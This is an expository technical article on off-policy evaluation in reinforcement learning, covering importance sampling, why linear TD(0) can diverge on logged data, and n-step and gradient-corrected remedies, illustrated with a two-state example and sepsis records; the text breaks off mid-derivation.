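# Off-policy evaluation with temporal-difference methods under distribution shift

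## Judging a new policy from another policy's records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy, or way of making decisions, would perform, using only data collected under a different policy. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose effects build up over time. It is useful when trying out the new policy would be expensive, dangerous or unethical. For example, a hospital could use years of treatment records, or an advertiser its logs of which ads it showed to whom, to estimate what a new rule would achieve before adopting it. Temporal-difference (TD) methods are one way to do this. They learn long-run predictions by adjusting each prediction to agree with the next one, which lets them use fragments of data that other methods have to discard. However, their estimates can be badly wrong when the distribution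 of the data differs from the one the new policy would produce.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. The researchers divided the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis into four-hour intervals. In each interval, a doctor had chosen one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid and one of five dose levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, giving 25 possible treatments. An algorithm learned a treatment rule from part of the records, and the researchers wanted to know whether patients would survive more often under that rule than under their doctors. Nobody had ever treated a patient by the rule, so they had to judge it from records of what doctors had done.

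### States, actions and values

At each time step, the system is in a *state* s, the decision-maker takes an *action* a, a *reward* r follows, and the system moves to a next state s′. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. We want to estimate the performance of the *target policy* π, which takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s). The *behaviour policy* μ is the one that produced the data. In the sepsis case, μ describes how the doctors chose treatments.

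A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight given to later rewards. The *return* is the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, and the *value function* v(s) is the expected return from state s if π chooses every action from then on. A value can also be defined for a state and action together, with π choosing every action after that one. Gottesman and colleagues gave a reward of +100 for survival at the last interval, −100 for death and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.95, an average stay of 13 intervals and a death rate of 21 per cent, the doctors' policy has a value of about 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21), or 30. A policy that saved every patient, with stays of the same length, would have a value of about 51.

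Most problems have far too many states to store a separate value for each in a table. The usual shortcut is to describe each state s by a short list of numbers, its *features* φ(s), and to predict its value as θᵀφ(s), the sum of the features after each is multiplied by a *weight*. Because all states share the same weights θ, learning from one state also changes the predictions for others.

Data from μ are the wrong data for a question about π in two respects. The actions come in the wrong proportions, since doctors give some treatments more often than the rule would. The states come in the wrong proportions too, because today's treatment affects what condition the patient is in tomorrow. *Distribution shift* covers both. For the actions there is a simple correction, the *importance ratio*

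ρ = π(a|s) / μ(a|s),

which is the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the behaviour policy's. Multiply any one-step quantity by ρ, average it over the actions μ takes in a given state, and the result is the average π would have produced, because μ × (π/μ) = π. The shift in states is much harder to deal with.

### A two-state example

A two-state toy system is enough to show both shifts and to check every estimator by hand. It adapts an example whose rewards are all zero from *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015).

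State 1 always leads to state 2, with a reward of −4. State 2 has two actions. Stay keeps the system in state 2 and gives a reward of +1, while return leads back to state 1 and gives no reward. This could describe a machine that earns money while it runs and costs money to restart. The discount factor is γ = 0.9, and there is a single feature, equal to 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so the predicted values of the two states are θ and 2θ.

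The target policy always Stays. From state 2 it receives +1 at every step, so the value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From state 1 it receives −4 and reaches state 2 one step later, so the value is −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. The true values 5 and 10 are in the same ratio as the features, so θ = 5 represents both exactly. If an estimator fails on this system, the cause is therefore not that the features can't represent the true values.

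The behaviour policy Returns with probability p and Stays with probability 1 − p. At p = 0.8 the possible steps are these:

| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Feature now, next | π | μ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the only one | 2 | −4 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Stay | 2 | +1 | 2, 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 2 | Return | 1 | 0 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The last three columns show the shift in actions. The distribution of states shifts too. Under μ, the system spends p/(1 + p) of its time in state 1, which is 4/9 here, and the other 5/9 in state 2. Under π, it leaves state 1 at the first step and never returns. Averaging the logged returns without correcting for these shifts would give the value of μ, which from state 2 is about −15.6, instead of the correct value for π, which is +10.

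### Reweighting whole trajectories

The classical repair is importance sampling, which reweights recorded sequences so that they resemble what π would have produced. Take a record of h steps, where h is the *horizon*. Its probability under any policy is a product of action probabilities, which depend on the policy, and transition probabilities, which do not. Divide the probability under π by the probability under μ and the transition probabilities cancel. What remains is the weight

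w = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₕ.

The estimator multiplies each record's return by its weight and averages over the n records. It needs no model of the environment and no features, and it is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is the true h-step value. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, analysed this method and several related ones for the case where every state has its own table entry.

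The variance of w, the product of the ratios ρ, can grow exponentially with the number of steps h. Each ratio averages 1 under μ, and so does w. If each ratio has the same variance V in every state, the average of ρ² is 1 + V, the average of w² over h steps is (1 + V)ʰ, and the variance of w is (1 + V)ʰ − 1. Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, reach the same conclusion using logarithms. Since log w is a sum of h terms, its variance grows in proportion to h, and taking the exponential makes the variance of w grow exponentially.

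If the records of the toy system start in state 2, the ratio at each step is 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so the average of w² after ten steps is 5¹⁰. Only records with ten Stays in a row contribute to the estimate. Such a run occurs about once in 9.8 million attempts, and has a weight of 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 and a return of 6.51. With a thousand ten-step records, the estimate is exactly 0 about 99.99 per cent of the time, and about 63,600 if one such run occurs. The average over many sets of records is 6.51, which is correct for ten steps, but no single set of a thousand can give an estimate near it. The full value, without truncation at ten steps, is 10. Coming within 0.1 of that takes 44 steps, and a run of 44 Stays occurs roughly once in 6 × 10³⁰ attempts.

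*Per-decision* importance sampling, a refinement of the plain method, weights each reward only by the ratios up to the action that produced it, because later actions cannot have affected it. In the toy system, the average squared size of the discounted terms then grows by a factor of 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 per step. This is slower than the factor of 5 for the average of w², but still too fast for the method to be practical. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) also proved, in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, that with a finite horizon the per-decision version is not guaranteed to have lower variance than the plain one.

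*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This keeps the estimate within the range of observed returns, though it is somewhat biased. On the toy system, the estimate would be undefined (0/0) until a run of ten Stays appeared, and 6.51 from then on. The main problem is how long that run takes to appear. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the weighted estimator can need a number of records of order 2ʰ just to cut its squared error by a constant factor. This problem became known as the "curse of horizon", after *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018).

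Similar problems occur with real records. Gottesman and colleagues held out 3,855 patients to test their learned sepsis policy. The policy was deterministic, so a single disagreement between doctor and policy sets a patient's weight to zero, and on average only 25 patients kept a non-zero weight. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 intervals compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action left only 167 patients with non-zero weights. The unweighted estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the ±100 range in which any true value must lie. Evaluating the learned policy on a model of the patients built from the records also gave an implausible value, about 70, when saving every patient in stays of average length would give only about 51.

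The problem persists in a more recent preprint, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), where one learned policy had an *effective sample size* of 1.0 on 500 held-out patients. Effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight on each record. It equals the number of records, n, when all weights are equal, and 1 when a single record has all the weight. The learned policy scored 1.0 even though the study capped the single-step ratios at 20. A policy of choosing treatments at random also scored 1.0.

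### The TD(0) update

The long product comes from waiting for the whole return before learning anything, and TD methods do not wait. Take one recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, and write φ and φ′ for the two feature lists. The current weights already supply a prediction θᵀφ′ of everything that follows s′, so r + γθᵀφ′ is a new estimate of the value of s. The *TD error* is the gap between this and the old estimate:

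δ = r + γθᵀφ′ − θᵀφ.

TD(0), the simplest method of the family, nudges the weights to shrink that gap:

θ ← θ + αρδφ,

where α is a small step size. Moving a prediction towards another prediction, with no final outcome in hand, is called *bootstrapping*.

The update needs only one ratio because only one action lies between s and s′. That ratio, ρ, corrects for how likely π was to take the action compared with the behaviour policy. Everything after s′ enters through θᵀφ′, which is already meant to be a prediction about π, so the behaviour policy's later actions don't enter this update and need no correction.

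In the toy system, leaving state 1 has ρ = 1 and δ = −4 + 0.9 × 2θ − θ = 0.8θ − 4. A Stay has ρ = 5 and δ = 1 + 0.9 × 2θ − 2θ = 1 − 0.2θ. A Return has ρ = 0, so it doesn't change θ. At the correct weight, θ = 5, both errors are zero, so no update changes it. If θ = 10 and α = 0.1, leaving state 1 raises θ by 0.1 × 1 × 4 × 1 = 0.4, and a Stay lowers it by 0.1 × 5 × 1 × 2 = 1.

The importance ratio in a TD update on this system never exceeds 5. A log of a thousand time steps holds about 444 departures from state 1 and 111 Stays, and TD(0) can use all of them. Trajectory importance sampling over ten steps would most likely have no usable data in the same log.

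There is a catch. The ratio ρ repairs the mix of actions within each state and leaves the mix of states as μ made it, with 4/9 of the recorded steps starting in a state that π leaves at once and for good. Both states share the one weight, so the mix matters, and for some values of p the updates on average drive θ away from 5 without limit. In principle one could restore the mix by multiplying together all the ratios since the log began. Sutton and colleagues dismiss this as infeasible for a process that runs on without end, since it brings the exploding product straight back. (Later estimators try to learn directly how much more often π would visit each state.)

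### What the logs must contain

Some failures have nothing to do with the choice of estimator, because the information is missing from the data.

Any method that uses ρ needs the probability μ(a|s) of each recorded action. A software policy can log this probability as it acts, but when doctors made the decisions, analysts have to estimate it by fitting a model of the doctors' behavior. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) evaluates the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, using several alternative models of the physicians' behavior, including a logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of neural network. Small errors in such a model compound. If the analyst of the toy system estimates the chance of Stay as 0.25 instead of 0.2, the ratio is 4 instead of 5, and after ten such steps the weight is too small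 by a factor of 9.3. Fitted Q evaluation, a batch method related to TD, does not need ρ because it assigns values to state-action pairs, though the log must still show which action was taken.

The policies must also overlap, meaning that in any state where π might take an action, μ must sometimes take it too. Xie and colleagues add that μ must sometimes reach every state π would reach, and point out that no estimator can be consistent without this condition. At p = 1 the toy log contains no Stay actions, so it would be identical whether staying gave a reward of +1 or −100. The AI Clinician's developers accepted a version of this limit in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), namely that the records support little inference where the two policies differ, whichever policy was right.

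Overlap that barely holds is not much better than none, even over a short horizon. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated learned drug choices for 44,894 stroke patients in a Korean registry, with just two decisions per patient. The effective sample size was 93.6 and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. That weight is the product of two ratios, so at least one recorded treatment must have had an estimated probability below one in 30 million. Even the rarest treatment in the registry went to 1.7 per cent of patients, so the model of the doctors' behaviour was probably wildly overconfident about particular patients.

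Thin overlap can also make a bad policy look good. When Gottesman and colleagues applied weighted per-decision importance sampling to a policy of never treating anyone, it appeared to beat all the others. The only patients left with any weight were those whose doctors had given neither drug, and doctors withhold treatment from people who are less ill. Correct weights would offset this by counting the rare untreated but severely ill patients many times over, but the records contain hardly any such patients, so the estimate stays too high. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the same argument for leaving out statistical off-policy evaluation altogether. That seems to me defensible for that data but too pessimistic as a general rule.

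Finally, the recorded state must contain enough information to predict what follows. Textbooks often assume this. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard simplification as assuming that the observation reveals the environment's hidden state. In practice, the assumption fails when people act on information that isn't logged. Suppose state 2 of the toy system has good days and bad days, equally common and unrecorded. Stay gives a reward of +3 on a good day and −1 on a bad one, so the average is still +1 and the value of always staying is still 10. Suppose also that the operator behind μ can tell which kind of day it is, and chooses Stay on 30 per cent of good days and 10 per cent of bad ones. Stay still appears in the log with frequency 0.2, so its ratio is still 5. But three of every four logged Stays fall on good days, so their average reward is +2. As data accumulates,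 trajectory importance sampling will converge on a value of 20 for state 2 instead of 10.

Gottesman and colleagues stress that no test on the log alone can rule out that relevant information is missing; that requires someone who knows how the decisions were made. Compressing the records can do similar damage even when everything relevant was measured. The same team sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, treated each cluster as a state and learned a policy. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26 per cent of treatment choices.

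The stroke registry may contain an example of hidden or badly handled severity. Rhee's first estimates, from fitted Q evaluation, put the learned policy ahead of the physicians by up to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) on a scale where a clinically meaningful difference is 0.167. After Rhee subtracted from the outcomes whatever a model could predict from the patient's condition at admission, the lead shrank to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). That prediction is the same for a given patient under either policy, so subtracting it cannot change the true gap between two fixed policies. Some of the drop may have occurred because Rhee also retrained the policy on the adjusted outcomes. The rest would be an error in the original estimates, which counted the effects of how ill patients were at admission as effects of the policy.

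## Why temporal-difference learning can diverge on logged data

TD(0) learns from one recorded step at a time, but over a long log it is the average of its updates that decides where the weights go. To find that average, put the definition of the TD error δ into ρδφ and separate out the part that depends on θ:

ρδφ = ρrφ − ρφ(φ − γφ′)ᵀθ.

Write b for the average of ρrφ over the data, and A for the average of ρφ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ. The expected update is then

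θ ← θ + α(b − Aθ).

A is the *TD matrix*. The ratio ρ makes it an average over the steps the target policy would take from the states the behaviour policy visited. The weights that solve Aθ = b are the *TD fixed point*, where the expected update is zero.

The toy system has a single feature, so A and b are plain numbers. State 1 contributes 1 × (1 − 0.9 × 2) = −0.8 to A, and state 2 contributes 2 × (2 − 0.9 × 2) = 0.4, each in proportion to the time the log spends there. At p = 0.8 those shares are 4/9 and 5/9, so

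A = 4/9 × (−0.8) + 5/9 × 0.4 = −0.133.

Similarly, b = 4/9 × (−4) + 5/9 × 2 = −0.667. Dividing b by A gives the correct weight, θ = 5, but TD(0) moves away from this solution. Each expected update multiplies the error θ − 5 by 1 − αA, which is 1.0133 when α = 0.1, so the error doubles about every 52 steps. Starting from θ = 6, a thousand expected updates put θ about 565,000 away from 5. A smaller α slows the divergence but doesn't prevent it, since 1 − αA is above 1 for every positive α.

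Learning from an actual log diverges a little more slowly. At α = 0.1, each departure from state 1 multiplies the error by 1.08, each Stay multiplies it by 0.8, and each Return leaves it unchanged. Over a thousand-step log with 444 departures and 111 Stays, the error therefore grows by a factor of 1.08⁴⁴⁴ × 0.8¹¹¹, or about 12,000.

### The stability condition

With several features, the same reasoning applies one direction at a time. Let e be the difference between θ and the TD fixed point. Each expected update turns e into (I − αA)e, where I is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of A is a direction that A only rescales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue, so the update multiplies the part of e in that direction by 1 − αλ. Eigenvalues can be complex numbers, in which case the error rotates as it grows or shrinks. The squared size of the multiplier is

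|1 − αλ|² = 1 − 2α Re(λ) + α²|λ|²,

where Re(λ) is the real part of λ. If Re(λ) is positive, any α below 2Re(λ)/|λ|² makes this less than 1 and the error shrinks. If Re(λ) is zero or negative, no positive α will do. So the expected update can be stable, meaning that it converges to the same weights from any starting point, only if every eigenvalue of A has a positive real part. When they all do, a small enough α is sufficient.

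In the toy system the only eigenvalue is A itself, which works out as (0.4 − 0.8p)/(1 + p). It is negative for every p above 1/2:

| Probability of Return, p | Share of time in state 2 | A | Factor on the error per expected update, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (on-policy) | 1 | +0.4 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | +0.2 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | −0.133 | 1.013 |
| close to 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.02 |

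The threshold is at 1/2 because, above it, the updates from state 2 no longer offset the update from state 1. Suppose θ is too high. When the system leaves state 1, it moves from a state with predicted value θ to one with predicted value 2θ, so the update raises θ further, by an amount proportional to 0.8. Steps that start in state 2 lower θ by an amount proportional to 0.4 on average, and a visit lasts 1/p steps on average. The total correction per visit is thus proportional to 0.4/p, which is less than 0.8 whenever p is above 1/2. Under the target policy, the system would stay in state 2 indefinitely, and the correction would always outweigh the increase. In the log, the behaviour policy usually leaves before the correction is complete, and the step on which it leaves has ρ = 0, so TD(0) makes no update on that step.

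### Why on-policy data are safe

If the target policy produced the data, A passes the test whatever the features. Sutton and colleagues give a short proof, based on an argument in Sutton's original 1988 paper on TD learning.

Let Φ be the table of features, with one row per state. Let D be the diagonal matrix whose entries d(s) are the shares of time the data spend in each state, and let P hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the target policy. Writing out the average gives

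A = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ.

The proof shows that A is *positive definite*, meaning that yᵀAy is positive for every non-zero real vector y. The eigenvalues of A therefore have positive real parts. If u + iv is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, then Re(λ) times the eigenvector's squared length equals uᵀAu + vᵀAv, which is positive.

Let K = D(I − γP), so that A = ΦᵀKΦ. If no feature is redundant, Φy is non-zero whenever y is, so A is positive definite if K is. Because xᵀKx is half of xᵀ(K + Kᵀ)x, K is positive definite exactly when K + Kᵀ is. A symmetric matrix is positive definite if each diagonal entry is positive and larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The diagonal entries of K are positive and the rest are zero or negative, so K + Kᵀ meets this condition exactly when, for each state, the row sum of K plus the column sum of K is positive.

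Each row of P is a probability distribution over next states, so it sums to 1. Row s of K therefore sums to (1 − γ)d(s), which is positive for any data that include state s.

The column sums need one more fact. Written as a row vector, they are

dᵀ(I − γP) = dᵀ − γdᵀP.

On-policy, the distribution d is *stationary*, meaning that if the state follows d now, it still follows d after another step under the target policy (dᵀP = dᵀ). The column sums are therefore the entries of (1 − γ)dᵀ, which are all positive. This completes the proof.

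### The step that fails off-policy

When the states come from the behaviour policy μ, the importance ratios still correct the actions, so P is still the transition matrix of the target policy π and the row sums are still positive. But D now holds the behaviour policy's state shares, which are stationary under μ but generally not under π. The equation dᵀP = dᵀ therefore generally fails, and so does the last step of the proof, which depends on it.

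The column sum for state s is d(s) minus γ times the share of probability that would flow into s if the target policy took one step from the logged states. It turns negative when the target policy would send much more traffic to s than the log contains. In the toy system at p = 0.8,

K = [0.444, −0.4; 0, 0.056],

with the semicolon separating the two rows. The column sums are 0.444 and −0.344. One step of the target policy puts the system in state 2 with certainty, whereas the log spends only 5/9 of its time there. Multiplying K on both sides by the feature values (1, 2) gives back A = −0.133.

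A negative column sum signals possible divergence but doesn't prove it. At p = 0.3, the second column still sums to −0.131, but A is +0.123 and TD(0) is stable. Whether TD(0) diverges depends on the features as well as the states.

### Two classic counterexamples

*Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) showed that TD-style methods with guarantees for lookup tables can become unstable with function approximation, even if it is linear. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), in Baird's original example five outer states all led to one inner state under the target policy, and the data covered the six states uniformly.

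The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* describe a seven-state version that has become standard. The "solid" action leads to the seventh state, and the "dashed" action leads to one of the first six at random. The behaviour policy takes the dashed action 6/7 of the time, so it visits all seven states equally often. The target policy always takes the solid action. The discount factor is 0.99 and every reward is 0, so the true value of every state is 0. With eight weights, θ₁ to θ₈, the predicted value is 2θᵢ + θ₈ for each state i of the first six and θ₇ + 2θ₈ for the seventh. Setting all the weights to 0 represents the true values exactly.

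The slides start with θ₇ = 10 and every other weight equal to 1. The upper states have predicted values of 3 and the seventh has 12. From an upper state, the solid action gives a TD error of 0.99 × 12 − 3 = 8.88, which pushes up the shared weight θ₈. From the seventh state, the error is 0.99 × 12 − 12 = −0.12, which pushes θ₈ down slightly. θ₈ rises overall when all seven states are counted equally. Each increase in θ₈ raises the seventh state's predicted value twice as much as an upper state's, and the weights eventually go to infinity. This happens for any positive step size, even if the algorithm uses exact expected updates for all seven states at once, so sampling noise is not the cause. Convergence is guaranteed if the updates instead follow the target policy's distribution of states.

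Such failures do not always require a large mismatch between the two policies. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that on-policy linear TD converges with probability 1 in a finite system if the features are not redundant and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. They also proved that for any stationary distribution and any different sampling distribution, however close the two are, there is a system with that stationary distribution, and a set of linear features, on which TD(0) diverges.

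They also constructed a nonlinear approximator that diverges under TD. They described it as somewhat contrived and left open whether more standard choices, such as neural networks, could also diverge.

### The deadly triad

Learning can diverge when it uses function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data together, a combination that Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the *deadly triad*. Any two of these are safe together. The toy system at p = 0.8 shows the effect of removing each one.

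In this example, TD(0) converges if each state has its own weight, as in a lookup table, instead of sharing one through function approximation. A then becomes K, whose eigenvalues, 0.444 and 0.056, are both positive. Tabular TD(0) also converges in any other system whose log covers every state, because each diagonal entry of K exceeds the combined size of the other entries in its row, which keeps the real parts of the eigenvalues positive. Raising the value of state 1 in a table doesn't change the value of state 2, as it does with a shared weight, so errors can't compound. Most real problems, though, have too many states for a table.

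Without bootstrapping, each prediction moves towards a complete observed return. The matrix in the update is then the feature covariance Σ, the average of φφᵀ, which in this example is 4/9 × 1 + 5/9 × 4 = 2.67. Σ is positive definite for any data, as long as no feature is redundant. But removing bootstrapping brings back the variance of trajectory importance sampling, which grows exponentially with trajectory length.

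On-policy data give A = +0.4. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, is a successful example of on-policy learning. It used bootstrapping and a neural network, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that its training data came from the same self-play policy whose value it was estimating. Off-policy evaluation can't rely on such data because, by definition, it estimates one policy's value from data collected under another.

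### Deep networks

Deep Q-networks (DQNs) learned to play many Atari video games, even though the triad seems to imply that deep Q-learning should fail. A DQN has all three parts of the triad, since it uses a neural network to predict the value of each action, bootstraps from its own predictions, and trains on stored experience from its earlier policies.

Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, studied how each part of the triad affects divergence. They trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each, for about 20 million frames per run. They varied bootstrapping by using returns of 1, 3 or 10 observed steps before relying on a prediction, and function approximation by using four sizes of network. They varied how off-policy the data was by replaying transitions with large TD errors more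 often than others, to four degrees, with and without a partial importance-sampling correction. They also compared four ways of computing the bootstrapped prediction.

Rewards in these games lay between −1 and 1 after clipping, and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in size. Van Hasselt and colleagues called any run whose predictions went beyond 100 a case of *soft divergence*. No run diverged without limit. Soft divergence, however, was common:

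| Setting | Share of runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning, all settings | 61% |
| Standard Q-learning, 1-step returns | 94% |
| Standard Q-learning, 10-step returns | 21% |
| Standard Q-learning, smaller to larger networks | 53% to 67% |
| Standard Q-learning, weakest to strongest prioritisation | 52% to 77% |
| Double Q-learning, weakest to strongest prioritisation | 2% to 23% |

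Double Q-learning chooses the best next action with one network and evaluates it with another, an older copy refreshed only occasionally. This reduces the upward bias that comes from always taking the highest prediction, and it keeps an update from immediately changing its own target. A variant that reduced the bias but kept bootstrapping from the network being trained diverged softly in 33 per cent of runs, so both changes seem to help.

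Soft divergence was rarer with less bootstrapping and with less distorted data, as the linear theory suggests for these two parts of the triad. For the third part, network size, the researchers had expected larger networks to be more stable because they would act more like a table. With standard Q-learning, larger networks were instead less stable, although they often played better.

Predictions often climbed past a million and then came back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a two-state system with features 1 and 2 and no rewards. If the predicted value is θ(φ + u), where u is a second learned number, the predictions rise sharply and then converge to the correct value of 0. Extra flexibility can thus make divergence temporary instead of permanent, at least in this case.

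These results are less reassuring for policy evaluation than for playing Atari. Some of the Q-learning runs had predictions around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, probably because the actions remained in roughly the right order, which is all that matters for choosing among them. Off-policy evaluation needs an accurate value, so a prediction of 1,000 is useless when the maximum is 100. DQN also keeps collecting data with its current policy, so it can try actions it overestimates and get returns lower than predicted, which is impossible with a fixed log. The multi-step returns in the experiment also had no importance ratios for the later actions, so some of their stability came in exchange for mixing in the value of older policies.

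Later work has not solved the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes DQN as subject to the danger of the triad. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, rejects the idea that target networks, which are copies of the network refreshed only occasionally, resolve it. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) addresses early warning of value divergence in soft actor-critic, a newer deep method, when it makes many updates for each new observation. None of this gives analysts a condition, like the one on A, that they could check before trusting a deep network's estimate.

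### When plain off-policy TD does converge

For linear features the picture is clearer, and several results from 2025 identify cases where TD(0) needs no modification.

Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie (2025), in *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains*, start from the same row-and-column check as the on-policy proof, but solve it for the discount factor. A is positive definite if, for every state s,

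γ < 2 / (1 + inflow(s)/d(s)),

where d(s) is the share of the data in state s and inflow(s) is the share that would be there after one step of the target policy. On-policy the two are equal, and the condition reduces to γ < 1. In the toy system at p = 0.8, state 2 has an inflow of 1 and a share of 5/9, so the condition is γ < 0.714. The true limit for the features 1 and 2 is 0.857, and even the worst possible choice of a single feature gives 0.854. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, and 0.9 is too high by any of these measures.

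The condition above implies that, at any fixed discount factor, TD(0) is stable for every system and every set of non-redundant features if the mismatch in the states is small enough. At γ = 0.9, it is enough for the data's share of each state to be within a factor of 1.10 of the target policy's. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 1.01. The counterexamples behind Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's negative result, which work for arbitrarily small mismatches, must therefore use discount factors arbitrarily close to 1.

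Nobody evaluating a new policy knows its state shares in advance, so Overmars and colleagues look for a condition on transition probabilities instead. They find one for *reversible* systems, in which every transition occurs as often in the long run as its opposite. Random walks are a standard example, and reversible models are common in queueing theory and statistical mechanics. For each pair of connected states, take the probability of moving from the first to the second and divide it by the probability of moving back. Let c ≥ 1 be the largest factor by which this ratio differs, in either direction, between the target and behaviour policies. If

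γ < 2/(c + 1),

then TD(0) converges with probability 1 to the TD fixed point. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, non-redundant features, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and that the two policies allow exactly the same transitions. Both systems must also be able to reach every state from every other without falling into a fixed cycle. The target policy's system need not be reversible as long as each of its transitions can also happen in the opposite direction.

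The theorem doesn't cover the toy system, because the target policy never leaves state 2. Suppose instead that it Returns with probability ε. At p = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, the theorem guarantees convergence if ε is between about 0.65 and 0.98. But A is now ε − 0.133, so TD(0) is stable for any ε above 0.133. Overmars and colleagues also found a significant gap between the guaranteed and actual ranges in their numerical tests. Knowing more about the system narrows the gap somewhat. For a simple random walk that moves right twice as often as left under the target policy and four times as often in the data, the general theorem guarantees convergence for γ up to 0.667, and a version for walks with constant drift raises the limit to 0.75.

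At γ = 0.99, the theorem applies only when c is below 1.02, so the new policy can differ very little from the one that generated the data. Reversibility also poorly describes many of the systems people most want to evaluate. The sepsis records, for example, contain transitions from intensive care to death but none in the other direction.

Stability is a separate question from whether the equation Aθ = b has a solution. Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, show that Aθ = b has a solution for every possible set of rewards exactly when A has the same rank as the feature table Φ, a condition they call *rank invariance*. The toy system violates this condition at p = 1/2, where Φ has rank 1 and A is 0. With the usual rewards, b is also 0, so the expected update leaves θ unchanged. If the reward for Stay were +2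 instead of +1, b would be 1.33, no θ would solve the equation, and the expected update would raise θ by the same amount at every step, without limit. Wu and colleagues reasonably consider rank invariance a mild condition, since it fails at only one value of p here. They also prove that on-policy TD converges without the usual assumption that no feature is redundant.

The remaining option is to bootstrap less without giving it up completely. An *n-step* method adds up n observed rewards before using a prediction, so the prediction counts with weight γⁿ instead of γ. Lim and Lee (2025), in *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove that n-step TD converges off-policy once n is large enough. For a related procedure that refits the weights completely in each round, they give an explicit sufficient condition:

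γⁿ × ‖Σ⁻¹ΦᵀD‖ × ‖Φ‖ < 1,

where ‖·‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the matrix. In the toy system at p = 0.8, the two norms are 0.583 and 2, so the condition holds from n = 2 onwards. Two steps are enough for TD as well, since they change A from −0.133 to +0.147. In fact, two-step TD is stable on this system for every p below 1.

However, each two-step update must be weighted by the product of two importance ratios. Starting from state 2, only 4 per cent of the recorded two-step sequences consist of two Stays, and each of these has a weight of 25. Weights of this size are manageable here, but the number of steps needed for stability depends on the features and the discount factor, and each extra step multiplies the largest weight by five.

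## Gradient-corrected methods: GTD, GTD2 and TDC

Longer returns improve stability but produce larger importance weights. Gradient-corrected methods keep the one-step update, with its single ratio ρ, but change its direction. They move θ down the gradient of an error measure that is smallest at the TD fixed point. If this measure is convex, small enough steps lead to its minimum, whichever policy produced the data.

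### Why TD is not gradient descent

TD follows only part of the gradient of the squared TD error. Both predictions in δ = r + γθᵀφ′ − θᵀφ depend on θ, so the direction that reduces δ² fastest is δ(φ − γφ′). TD(0) instead makes a *semi-gradient* update along δφ, which treats the next prediction as a fixed target.

In the toy system at θ = 6, the transition out of state 1 gives δ = 0.8, so TD raises θ, even though this raises the target by more than the prediction. The full-gradient update is proportional to 0.8 × (1 − 1.8) = −0.64, so it lowers θ.

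In general, TD doesn't follow the gradient of any other objective either. If the expected update b − Aθ were the gradient of some function, its matrix of derivatives, −A, would have to be symmetric, and A usually isn't. For example, with a separate weight for each state, A is the toy system's K, whose off-diagonal entries are −0.4 and 0. With the usual single feature, A is a number, so TD does descend an objective, ½A(θ − 5)². But at p = 0.8, A is negative, so this objective is an upside-down parabola with no minimum for TD to reach.

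### The Bellman error and the double-sampling problem

The most obvious objective is the *Bellman error*. Take the average TD error in each state under the target policy, square it, and average over the states in the data:

BE(θ) = Σₛ d(s) (E[ρδ | s])².

Half of its downhill gradient is

Σₛ d(s) × E[ρδ | s] × E[ρ(φ − γφ′) | s].

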